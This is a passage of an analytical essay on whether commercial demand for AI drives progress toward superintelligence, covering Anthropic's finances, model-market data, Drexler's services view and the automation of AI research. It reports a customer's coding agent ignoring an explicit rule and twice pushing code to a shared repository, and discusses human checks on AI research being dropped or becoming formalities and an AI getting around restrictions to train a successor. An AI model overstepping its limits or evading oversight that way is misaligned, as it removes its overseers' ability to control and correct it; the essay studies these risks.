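The third quarter offers a rough test, because revenue growth slowed sharply, from 144% in the second quarter to 47%. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical quality during those months, while customers were impressed by a rival, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He also mentions claims that summer is a slow season. Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters. Adding that back would have raised third-quarter growth only to about 52%. If thezvi is right about quality, customers were comparing models closely enough for a few weak months to slow a developer's growth. But some slowdown was likely anyway, because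 growth of 144% was unlikely to last.

Studies of OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests on to many different companies' models, come closer to showing how buyers choose. Switching models there usually takes little more than changing a setting. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) tracked daily use before and after the launches of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini Flash 2.0 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Users took up the improved models quickly, and demand for each settled within a few weeks. Some of that demand was new and some was drawn from existing models, in proportions that varied by release. The developer benefits from both, but only new demand brings more money to the industry as a whole. Demand drawn from existing models gives each company a reason to keep up with the others.

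According to the same study, it is puzzling that demand for particular models persists when switching seems so easy. Customers may be loyal to a brand, or they may have found that different models suit different jobs.

Price seems to matter less than one might guess. *State of AI* (2026), which draws on 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, compared what models cost with how much people used them and found almost no relationship across the market. Claude Sonnet 4 cost about 37 times as much as a small open model, Qwen 2 7B, and was far more popular. The study concludes that expensive closed models serve high-value tasks and that cheap open ones handle volume. (A developer releases an open model for others to run, and sells a closed one only as a service.)

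That comparison doesn't show that buyers ignore price. Expensive models are often better, so a flat line could mean that higher quality roughly offsets higher price. A better test of price sensitivity would be how usage changes when the price of the same model changes. Still, if people would not pay for quality at all, the cheapest adequate model should have taken nearly all the traffic, and in 2025 it hadn't.

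### When cheaper or steadier is good enough

By 2026, cheap models had taken much of the traffic on OpenRouter. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models handled about 80% of the tokens there between May and September 2025, although open models reached about 90% of their performance. It reports that closed models cost around six times as much, though the average prices it gives ($1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens) differ by a factor of eight. It also cites an estimate that switching to open models would be worth around $25 billion a year. By July 2026, according to the paper, closed models from the four leading US laboratories had only 23% of the traffic.

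The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers all closed models and the second covers only those from four companies. But that difference can't easily explain such a large fall. The fall counts against the byproduct argument, because buyers had decided that for many tasks the most capable model was not worth the extra money.

However, this counts against the argument less than the 23% suggests, because developers depend on revenue, not token volume. If the 2025 price gap still held and everything outside the 23% sold at the open-model price, the four laboratories would have collected between 64% and 71% of the spending. Their absolute usage also kept rising. A developer whose older models face cheap competition has more reason to produce a better one, because it can still charge extra for that. But the period in which it can charge extra may become too short to pay for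 the work.

Some of Anthropic's cheap competition may come from its own customers. OnlyCFO reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in 2026 came from companies that broke its usage rules, and believes most of them were using Claude's output to improve their own models. If so, these customers valued Claude's capability highly, but the models they improved with it will make it harder for Anthropic to sell that capability.

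Other buyers would choose reliability over intelligence. The blog Tech Trenches gives one paying developer's account of 2026. The developer found that Opus 4.6 stopped following instructions within weeks, and went back to 4.5. One of the developer's coding agents ignored a rule written in capitals and twice sent code to a shared repository. For most of the year, the developer wrote, "the newest model was the one I avoided". This is a single customer with an obvious grievance, and the 80% figure shows that most spending went the other way. But the table of 50 actions would lead one to expect this complaint. A model that scores higher on difficult problems but fails slightly more often on routine instructions can be worth less to someone who delegates.

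Whether this weakens the byproduct argument depends on how developers achieve reliability. Improving a system's ability to detect its own mistakes and interpret what its user meant makes it more capable and leads toward more autonomy. Developers could also make a system more reliable by restricting what it is allowed to do, but demand for that kind of reliability would not lead toward superintelligence.

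Some customers also mainly want company or entertainment. *Demand for LLMs* notes that a disproportionate share of OpenRouter's traffic comes from programming and from apps in which people talk to invented characters. People who use the character apps may care more about a model's charm than its intelligence. Their demand probably matters little to Anthropic, which earned only about a sixth of its 2025 revenue from subscriptions, but it could matter much more to a developer that depends on consumers.

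#### Little sign of profit among the buyers

There is little evidence that businesses spending nine times as much on AI as a year ago are benefiting from it. In *The State of AI in 2026* (2026), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their earnings, the same share as a year earlier. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share scaling up their use of agents rose from 27% to 40% over that year. OnlyCFO also doubts that most of Anthropic's customers are seeing faster growth or lower costs to match their bills.

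The share could stay flat at 37% while those companies see large and growing benefits, because the survey question only distinguishes some effect from none. Companies can also take years to reorganise enough for a new tool to affect profit. But a flat share is equally compatible with a lot of spending on experiments that managers will eventually cancel.

Adoption across the wider economy has also been gradual. The share of businesses that reported using AI in a regular US Census Bureau survey rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok.

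These surveys are consistent with Anthropic's accounts because they count firms rather than dollars. According to Sacra, a research company, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months, and together they accounted for 74% of Anthropic's revenue. Another 40 million or so smaller customers brought in the rest. A developer can therefore profit from a better model if it has enough heavy users, even if most firms don't adopt AI. This makes the reward large at present but rather vulnerable to losing a few customers. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) points out that the five biggest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can leave at any time. If the profits don't arrive, a few cancellations could undo much of the growth.

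### Does each model pay for the next one?

A developer can lose money every year even if each of its models is a good investment. Suppose its first model costs 1 unit to develop and earns 2 units the following year, after running costs. The second costs 3 and will earn 6. In the year it develops the second model, the company takes in 2 units, spends 3 and reports a loss of 1, even though the first model earned twice what it cost to develop. It would report the same loss if the second model were going to earn nothing. Whether past models earned back their costs therefore has to be checked separately from whether current revenue covers current development.

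On the first, Anthropic's record is good. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that in the first half of 2026 the company kept 66% of its revenue after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. That is about $10.8 billion, which is more than its whole operating loss for 2025. It seems, then, that customers repaid the previous year's losses within six months. (This is slightly generous, since some of the models on sale in those months were partly the product of money spent in 2026.)

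The company put most of that money into further development. It spent about $8.9 billion on compute (chips, data centres and the power to run them) in the half-year, of which $2.4 billion went on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Over the first nine months of 2026, operating costs exceeded revenue of $33.2 billion by only $1.3 billion, or about 4%. The third quarter's loss included $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter.

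In 2026, customers covered nearly all the cost of the models then in development. In 2024, operating losses were almost eight times revenue, and investors paid for that year's models because they expected later ones to follow.

Profit is harder to define here because each model has a short life. Accountants count development separately from the cost of serving customers, which makes sense for ordinary software that sells for years after it is written. But Anthropic has to replace most of its revenue-earning models within months. OnlyCFO calculates that counting half of the research and development budget as a cost of serving customers, a share it admits is arbitrary, would lower Anthropic's gross margin for the first half of 2026 from around 85% to about 55.5%.

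This strengthens the byproduct argument. If customers abandon old models so fast, a developer that skips a generation loses existing revenue as well as potential new revenue. In the worked example, the 10 units for taking the next step may therefore understate the incentive, because declining it also puts the revenue from earlier steps at risk. This holds only while competitors keep releasing better or cheaper models. If all developers paused together, customers would have nothing better to switch to.

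#### What the investors are paying for

Most of the money investors have put into Anthropic has not gone into any model yet. By June 30, 2026, the company had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, as thezvi points out. It raised another $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Tech Trenches. Present revenue can account for the steps up to 2026, but this capital is meant to fund later ones.

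Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that about $69.8 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 30. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in $67.8 billion over that time. Without further growth, revenue would therefore not quite cover the compute and would leave nothing for staff or partner fees. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to get through such a year but not to continue that way indefinitely. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts alone will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver in full, about 50% more than annual revenue at the third-quarter pace.

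Growth of that size would not be extraordinary for a company that has just grown 47% in three months. An investor could bet on more customers and more delegated work without believing in superintelligence. The company's valuation is more ambitious. The Standard reports that it has fallen from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion, which is still about 22 times annualized third-quarter revenue. Some of that must rest on models that do not exist yet, but it is difficult to tell from a share price how capable buyers think those models will have to be.

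Some contracts can also be ended early. Anthropic can end a deal with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027. But it has to pay Google and Amazon at least $224.5 billion in total whether or not it uses the computers. Once the company has agreed to pay for compute, using it to train another model adds little cost, so training that model may look worthwhile even if it would not have justified the original contract.

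All these figures are for one company, which is probably a favorable example, since Anthropic grew unusually fast and chose to go public when its accounts looked good. OpenAI has delayed its listing until 2027, so outsiders cannot yet check in the same detail whether its customers pay for its next model. Anthropic also has not named its five largest customers. If some of them are startups that pay for Claude with their investors' money, then part of what looks like demand from buyers is also a bet by investors.

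## Whether useful AI has to become general and superhuman

Even if customers keep paying for better AI, the improvements might not lead to superintelligence. A hospital might buy a better scan reader every year, a bank a better fraud detector and a law firm a better contract checker, until each product beat every human specialist at its task but could do nothing else. The byproduct argument requires two conditions, either of which could easily hold without the other. Customers must pay for systems that do most kinds of cognitive work, and they must keep paying for improvements after AI passes the best human experts.

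### Drexler's alternative: many bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, gives the most detailed picture of a market without a general agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He starts from the premise that people want AI systems to provide services, meaning tasks performed for a client, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. No single service requires every skill, so developers can meet growing demand by adding more services.

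Drexler calls the eventual result comprehensive AI services. He pictures all possible tasks as a space, with each service as a tile that covers part of it. When a client brings a task that falls in a gap, a service that develops other services builds one to cover it. The client waits longer and pays more the first time. With enough services, the collection can do whatever a general agent could do. Drexler writes that the "comprehensive" in his term is effectively equivalent to the "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

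Drexler argues that even AI research can be automated without a general agent. Research consists of tasks such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips. These tasks depend on each other only loosely, and none requires competence at everything. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate each of these, and progress will speed up even if no system ever modifies itself. This process could still produce a general agent.

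He also expects competition to keep services focused, because a developer who optimises a translation system for quality and cost will remove whatever doesn't help it translate. Carlsmith, by contrast, suggests that training on complicated tasks may produce planning that nobody designed. Who is right probably depends on the task. Translating a document has a clear beginning and end, whereas managing a company's supplies for a year benefits from planning throughout.

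Drexler accepts that people will want systems that plan and act, and he counts agents with bounded tasks among the services. He sees little practical reason to build one agent that keeps modifying itself and pursues open-ended goals. But he thinks somebody will probably build it anyway unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to realise the dream of AGI. This is nearly the reverse of the byproduct argument, since he expects commerce to lead to superhuman services, and the general agent to be built by people who want it for its own sake.

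### Why developers start with a general model

When Drexler was writing, recognising faces, playing Go and translating French were usually done by separate networks, and he thought it would be surprising if one architecture turned out to be best for all three tasks. Since then, developers have found it practical to train one large model on a broad range of material and adapt it to many uses.

Suppose a general model costs 1,000 units to train and 2 more to adapt to each task, while a separate system for each task costs 50. For 10 tasks, the general model costs 1,020 units and the separate systems cost 500. The general model becomes cheaper at 21 tasks, and for 200 tasks it costs 1,400 units while the separate systems cost 10,000.

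The same arithmetic applies to improvements. If an upgrade costs 100 units and adds 1 unit of value to each task, nobody who sells a single-task system will pay for it, but a developer whose model serves 200 tasks will earn back twice the cost. Even if each customer cares about only one task, the developer has a reason to improve whatever the tasks have in common. That reason is stronger when skills transfer between tasks, because work on one product then improves others at no extra cost.

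Specialised systems are cheaper to run because a small model uses less computing power per task. Suppose a general model does a job for $1 and a specialised one does it for 10 cents, but the specialised one takes $9 million of engineers' time to develop. It pays for itself after 10 million jobs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, conservatively estimates that the computing cost of a fixed workload falls at least fourfold a year. After three years at that rate, the saving per job would be 1.4 cents instead of 90, and the specialised system would need 640 million jobs to pay for itself. (Studies cited in the report found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen even faster, by factors of 5 to 13 a year.) Large companies do handle that many jobs, so specialisation can still be worthwhile,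 but falling prices raise the volume needed to justify it.

Specialised products can also depend on general models. A developer can train a small model on a larger general model's answers, or adapt the general model with a modest amount of further training. Customers may then see a narrow product even though much of its ability comes from a general model.

The market data also support this, but only indirectly. Most of the shift toward cheaper models on OpenRouter was from one general language model to another. Even a small, cheap one such as Qwen 2 7B will attempt translation, programming or legal questions. Customers who switched gave up some quality but could still use the model for many kinds of task. However, OpenRouter handles only language models, so its figures would not include a bank's own narrow fraud detector. Outside language, some narrow systems have clearly succeeded, such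 as AlphaFold, which only predicts protein structures.

Drexler expected specialisation to persist because it works so well in human organisations. As evidence from machine learning, he cited a translation system in which a managing component passed each sentence fragment to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts specialised during training without being assigned specialties, and the design allowed a model with 1,000 times the capacity. This is good evidence that division of labour is efficient, but the experts were all parts of one model. Developers have since used the same technique to make general models larger while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

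Specialisation between whole systems has been weaker. Genewein and colleagues say it is often superficial in current groups of AI agents, where the "specialists" may be copies of one general model with different instructions. The groups gain mostly from working in parallel, though the researchers think it is unclear whether this will last.

None of this refutes Drexler's point about agents, because he distinguishes what a system knows from what it tries to do. He argues that a translation service could benefit from deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering while still only translating text. Training economics favour broad knowledge, but whether a system also acts broadly depends on what its developer builds around it.

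### Whether a collection of services would be superintelligent

The definition of superintelligence does not require a single agent, so a collection of services could qualify. Genewein and colleagues also allow a superintelligence to be a collective, but they say it should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and should finish at least about ten times faster. They exclude AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo because each is superhuman in only one domain.

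A collection of narrow systems like AlphaFold would not be enough either, because somebody has to divide up problems and combine the results. Suppose a project takes 100 days of expert work, and AI services can do 90 of those days' work at 100 times human speed. The project still takes 10.9 days, because people do the rest at normal speed. If the services take over another 9 days' work, the total falls to about 2 days. Whether the collection is superintelligent can therefore depend on a small share of the tasks, and coordination is likely to be among the last to be automated. Drexler's full set of services includes one that coordinates the others and gives the client a single interface.

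Drexler disagrees with many forecasters about what form superintelligence will take, but he expects ordinary demand to lead to it. His view may make the original objection easier to answer. People who dread superintelligence often picture a single machine with its own goals, and someone unwilling to build that might happily build all of Drexler's services. He sees no clear boundary between the safe services and the unsafe agent, and notes that the services would make the agent easier to build.

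### Leaving out one of three properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre thinks people should deliberately stop short of building general agents. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) distinguishes three properties of AI systems: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He argues that systems that are not high in all three can be controllable tools, and that such tools could provide almost everything humanity wants from AI. He would forbid systems that are high in all three until their developers can guarantee that the systems are secure.

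Many useful products fit within this limit. A self-driving car can be autonomous and highly competent without being general, and an assistant can be general and competent while leaving every action to its user. Aguirre could be right that products like these would satisfy most people. But he does not expect the industry to stop there on its own, and he thinks the largest AI companies are pursuing a different goal.

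The byproduct argument suggests why even companies without that goal would find Aguirre's limit hard to keep. A general and competent assistant lacks only autonomy, which customers already pay for. Adding it may take little more than giving the same model access to tools and permission to continue. An autonomous but narrow product would need more development to combine all three properties. So the limit would keep companies with general assistants from adding the feature that is easiest for them to sell next.

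Chalmers considered a similar idea in 2010: AI that is good at tasks people need help with but lacks autonomy or goals of its own. He thought it might be a useful first step but would probably be unstable in the long run, because people would eventually create AI with cognitive capacities like their own, if only by emulating brains. He also raised the possibility that the best way to build intelligence is to build general intelligence, in which case highly capable narrow systems might not be feasible. Since then, AlphaFold has been a strong counterexample in protein structure prediction, but general systems have been the commercially successful ones for work done in language.

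### When more intelligence adds little value

Even a general AI might level off near human ability if buyers had little use for anything better. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that real-world limits cap the value of raw capability. Genewein and colleagues describe this as the possibility that even human-level AI has profound effects, but that these are no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and come slowly enough for societies to adapt.

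For example, the cap could apply to a company that needs one year to design a drug and nine years to test it. AI that designs ten times faster would save 0.9 years, and a further tenfold speedup would save only 0.09. The second improvement may be as technically impressive as the first, but it would be worth a tenth as much, and at some point the company would stop paying for new ones.

The cap is less firm if intelligence improves quality as well as speed. A smarter system can't make patients respond sooner, but it can design drugs that are more likely to work. If one drug in ten passes its trials, raising that to one in three would let the company avoid most of its failed trials, and trials take up the nine years and most of the money. Genewein and colleagues add that when AI takes over some tasks, the ones that still need people become economic bottlenecks, which increases the pressure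 to automate those too.

Contests are a more serious exception. An accountant who fills in a tax form perfectly gains nothing from a better system. But in computer security, trading or war, each side needs to be better than its opponent, so no level of performance can satisfy both. Genewein and colleagues give the example of cyber-defence, where cheaper and more available AI leads both attackers and defenders to use much more of it.

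I think demand for superhuman ability will be uneven, but even uneven demand is probably enough for the byproduct argument if one model serves all uses. A developer can charge security firms and drug companies for the improvement and sell the same model to accountants who don't need it. If the most demanding customers want abilities that nobody else can use, the developer might make a separate product for them, and the superhuman part of the market could stay narrow.

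### When the rewarded skill is the wrong one

Chalmers had named two relevant obstacles when setting out his argument. One is that an AI may keep improving in one capacity without gaining other important ones.

Chalmers states the problem without relying on any single measure of intelligence. Let G be a self-amplifying capacity, meaning that systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with more G. His example is programming ability. Let H be some other capacity people care about, such as doing science or making peace. An explosion in G produces an explosion in H only if G "loosely tracks" H, meaning that for any level of H, however high, some level of G guarantees it.

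This is a weak requirement in one way, because H may grow far more slowly than G. If H were the base-10 logarithm of G, G would have to rise from 100 to 10,000 to raise H from 2 to 4, but a high enough G would still guarantee any given level of H. If H were instead 10G/(G + 10), it would approach 10 but never reach it.

The byproduct argument adds another capacity, the one that customers reward. Suppose they mostly reward skill at writing software. That skill might well be self-amplifying, since AI systems are software, but it might leave judgement about people or long-term strategy near the human level. The resulting system would be extremely good at programming but not superintelligent.

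Chalmers has two replies. First, the correlation only has to hold for some type of system that designers can keep building. Second, G can lead to H indirectly, by bringing the ability to *create* systems with H. For example, he doesn't expect better designers to be happier, but they might be better at designing happy systems. He calls the strength of these correlations an open question, but suspects that enough of them will hold to make any explosion interesting.

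Chalmers notes that the second reply works only if the designers choose to use this ability. In the byproduct argument, they need a reward for making that choice. A superb programmer that could design a superb diplomat will do so only if somebody pays for the diplomat. Drexler's service for developing services fits this condition well because it builds what clients ask for. It would cover any field with paying customers, which includes a large part of cognitive work, but it might neglect skills that few people buy, such as moral wisdom.

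There is some evidence that the correlations are real but incomplete. Genewein and colleagues list things that AI systems had done by 2026 at high cost, including a proof concerning fluid equations, the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another language in under two weeks, and multi-agent searches for new uses of existing drugs. Some of these are developers' own claims, and the examples are concentrated in mathematics and code, where answers are relatively easy to check. The researchers say current models still struggle with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning, and warn that self-improvement might stall where people lack good ways to evaluate the results.

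### Getting stuck on a hill

Chalmers also worries that gradual improvement could stall. Someone who only ever steps uphill may end up on top of a small hill with a mountain in view. AI development might likewise reach a local maximum, where no small change makes the system better even though much better systems exist.

Chalmers thinks this unlikely because a system can vary in so many ways that there will usually be some way to improve it. For example, if each possible change has an independent 1% chance of being an improvement, the chance that none of them helps is about 90% with 10 possible changes, but only 0.004% with 1,000. Designers can also do what he calls "hill-leaping", which means going straight to a promising region they can see some distance away, without having to improve at every point in between.

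Both replies are weaker when profit drives the process, because only technical improvements that pay for themselves count. If one in a hundred does, each change has a 0.01% chance of being a profitable improvement, and with 1,000 possible changes the chance of being stuck is back to about 90%. The true odds are unknown, and the changes wouldn't be independent. But a product can be stuck commercially even while engineers have many ideas for making it more intelligent.

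Hill-leaping requires someone to fund the leap before it earns anything. Companies do this with long research projects, and investors have been willing to finance years of losses in AI. If these funders expect the new region to yield better products, the leap still fits the byproduct argument. But the longer and riskier the leap, the more likely its funders are to have a more ambitious goal than next year's product.

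### Four routes from human-level AI

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes to superintelligence, which developers could follow at the same time. All four start from AI that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, so product improvements would first have to reach that level. How much further they could take AI towards superintelligence depends on the route.

**Scaling** means using more computing power, larger models and more data. It looks the easiest to pursue through product development, because companies already scale up to sell better products. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts gains in efficiency as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. They get this by multiplying yearly factors of about 1.5 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from growing investment and 3 from better algorithms.

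Investment is the factor that customers have to sustain. At 2.5 times a year, it would grow about 98-fold in five years. If revenue had to keep pace, Anthropic's would have to rise from $67.8 billion a year, its third-quarter rate, to $6.6 trillion, or about a fifth of current US GDP. If investment stayed flat, the other two factors would still multiply effective compute by about 1,800 in five years, assuming that algorithms kept improving as fast without the extra money. All three together would multiply it by 180,000.

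Scaling might be enough to produce superintelligence even if no individual model became much cleverer. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to superintelligence. They think the harder question is whether scaling can continue for long enough, since it takes a lot of money and energy, and the supply of high-quality text may run out later this decade.

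**New paradigms** are the least certain of the four. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the current approach needs additions to reach even human level, including better memory and the ability to keep learning after training. Customers would pay for those, since an assistant that remembers last month's project is more useful. A larger shift, such as a completely new architecture or a different kind of hardware, is closer to hill-leaping. Genewein and colleagues expect such shifts to come when the current approach hits a ceiling. A company that hit that ceiling would have a commercial reason to look for a new approach, but it might not find one, or its investors might not wait long enough.

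**Collectives of agents** fit the byproduct argument best. A company could add AI workers as it adds employees, each because it earns more than it costs, until together they could do things that no single worker or human organisation can. Genewein and colleagues, citing Drexler, think market dynamics could produce such groups without anyone designing them. They also say that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every worker at once, so a large AI company might need fewer layers of management than a human one. But they consider it an open research question how much more near-identical models can achieve together than separately. If the models all make the same mistakes, adding more of them may make the group faster without improving its judgement.

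**Recursive improvement** happens when AI helps to make better AI, and some of it follows from ordinary use. When a model solves a customer's problem, the developer may be able to keep the solution, check it and train the next model on it. Genewein and colleagues think this may be happening already, and expect the economic pressure to do it to grow as companies serve billions of users. The solutions need checking because training a model on its own unfiltered output can make it worse. Groups of agents could also specialise and put the resources this frees up into further specialisation, although current groups specialise too little for this to have much effect yet. Most people think of recursive improvement as AI systems writing better code and designs for their successors, but that requires a further decision by the developer to let them do the research.

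## AI research automation as an ordinary business decision

Letting AI systems design and test their own successors is the step people most often associate with superintelligence. A developer can take it for ordinary business reasons. Good AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and finishing a new model sooner lets the developer start selling it sooner.

Automating AI research can be worth a lot of money because it lets a company release models sooner. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1.3 billion a week. If its next model raised that by 10%, and automated research got the model out four weeks early, the extra revenue would be about $520 million. A manager could approve the research budget for that reason alone, without any opinion about what models will be like in ten years.

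AI labour also looks cheap. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude agents spent 800 hours on a research problem and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. A developer could rent the same chips to customers, so using them for research means giving up that revenue. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about choices like this one. One of them, formerly at a frontier developer, suggested that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, renting out the computing would be the better deal only if customers paid more than ten times its cost.

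Most of the people doing this work are aware of where it might lead. Twenty of the 25 researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 11 worked or had worked at frontier developers. The sample is not representative, since Field and colleagues invited 182 people and many who agreed had already published on related subjects. But the answers fit the version of the byproduct argument in which people foresee a bad outcome and the work goes ahead anyway.

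### From code completion to whole research projects

Seventeen of the 25 expected roughly the same progression, in which AI gets very good at programming first and at AI research soon after. Field and colleagues divide it into three stages. In the first, AI tools make researchers faster. In the second, AI systems handle parts of a project on their own while people set its direction. In the third, AI systems carry out complete research cycles, from idea to conclusion.

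Anthropic had largely finished the first stage by mid-2026. Its staff had earlier used chatbots to write short pieces of code, which they copied into a text editor. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

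For the second stage, Anthropic gives every model the same test. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This is real research work, but success is unusually easy to measure, because timing the code shows whether each attempt worked.

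The 800-hour experiment came closer to the third stage. The agents had to find out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results by how much they narrowed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97%. The agents had more time, perhaps ten times as much if the two people worked ordinary hours. They didn't choose the problem or the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

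A model's ability to choose the next step in research is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. It preferred the choice of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April. Since Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the staff. The rise from 51% is more informative, although a Claude model grading another may favour the same choices.

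Later figures suggest that the second stage is well under way. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that the share of its research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, as rated by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurement, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

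### Removing human checks one at a time

Moving through these stages means removing points where work has to wait for a person. At these points, someone reads the code before it is merged, approves the next experiment, decides whether to believe the result, or signs off on the next large training run. A developer can drop any of these checks and keep the rest.

Suppose AI systems propose 200 code changes a day and the staff can read 40. The company can hire enough reviewers to read the other 160, let most of the changes wait, or have software approve the ones that look least risky. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. It already has an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change, and it estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. So far the software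 is an additional check, but once it finds nearly everything the staff would find, a manager who still insists on human review will mainly be delaying the changes.

The same choice comes up with experiments. If a model's suggestions are usually better than a researcher's, asking the researcher first slows the work and may make it worse. One professor told Field and colleagues that when people become the bottleneck, companies "will try to remove the humans, by all means".

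Competition probably gives a developer a strong reason to drop frequent, small human checks but very little reason to drop rare, large ones. Spending ten minutes checking each of 200 daily changes takes more than 33 hours of staff time a day. Spending a day deciding whether to start a three-month training run delays the result by only about 1%, and a bad run wastes a lot of expensive computing.

A rare check can also remain in place but become less effective. If nobody has read most of the code or followed most of the experiments, the executive who approves the training run is relying on a summary that AI systems probably wrote. Chan and colleagues worry that people who participate less in research will lose the opportunity to notice problems and the expertise to fix them.

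It also matters who is harmed by a missed problem. If an unread change crashes a training run, the developer bears the loss, but if it makes the next model harder to control, much of the harm may be an externality that falls on people outside the company. A developer that counted only its own losses would keep the checks that protect its training runs longer than those that protect the public.

### Weak and strong recursion

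In his newsletter Hyperdimensional (2026), the policy writer Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, distinguishes two kinds of recursion that he thinks people confuse when they talk about AI improving itself. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. Ironworkers used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology can autonomously plan and carry out the development of its successor, which has never happened as far as Ball knows. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion at the AI companies and almost none of strong recursion.

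The byproduct argument easily accounts for weak recursion, since companies use their own products whenever those products are useful to them. It is less obvious that companies would reach strong recursion without someone deciding to pursue it.

Much of the transition could be gradual. As Drexler argued, research consists of many tasks that AI can take over separately. Planning can also be handed over in stages. An AI system might first choose the next test, later plan a month of experiments, and eventually decide what the next model should be good at. Ball's definition of strong recursion doesn't require the system to set its own ultimate purpose. A company could tell it to build whatever customers will like best, and the process would still qualify if the system did all the planning and building from there.

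Authority over large amounts of computing can't pass to AI systems so gradually. However capable a system is, it can't train a successor on a developer's chips until someone lets it or it gets around the restrictions. The second possibility is a security failure, which the byproduct argument doesn't need. So someone probably does make a deliberate choice, but it may be a small one that has nothing to do with superintelligence.

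Suppose executives have approved 50 of an AI system's research plans without changing any of them. They might reasonably see the next approval as a formality and let the system proceed without it. Yet if each plan had a 2% chance of containing a serious flaw, there would still be a 36% chance that all 50 were sound. Their experience would justify confidence that most plans are fine, which is what matters for the product, but it would be much weaker evidence about rare disasters.

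Ball is firmly against this last step. He thinks people must control the development of AI "not just in name but in actual fact", and he wants laws to enforce that worldwide. He doesn't want to ban weak recursion, partly because developers also rely on AI to monitor other AI systems and to do safety research. The distinction is useful for such a law only if regulators can tell when a developer has moved from weak recursion to the kind he opposes. If human approval gradually becomes a formality, the company's organisation chart won't show the change.

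### When faster research keeps getting faster

Removing a check makes research faster once. For progress to keep accelerating, the better AI has to speed up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. Economists have an equation for this, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces to a 1995 model of economic growth by Charles Jones:

g = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

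Here A is the quality of the software, for example how much useful work an AI system gets out of a given amount of computing, and g is the rate at which A grows. R is the amount of research input, and θ is a constant for how productive research is. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so twice as many usually get less than twice as much done. The exponent β is above zero because researchers find the easy ideas first, so improvements become harder to find as the software gets better.

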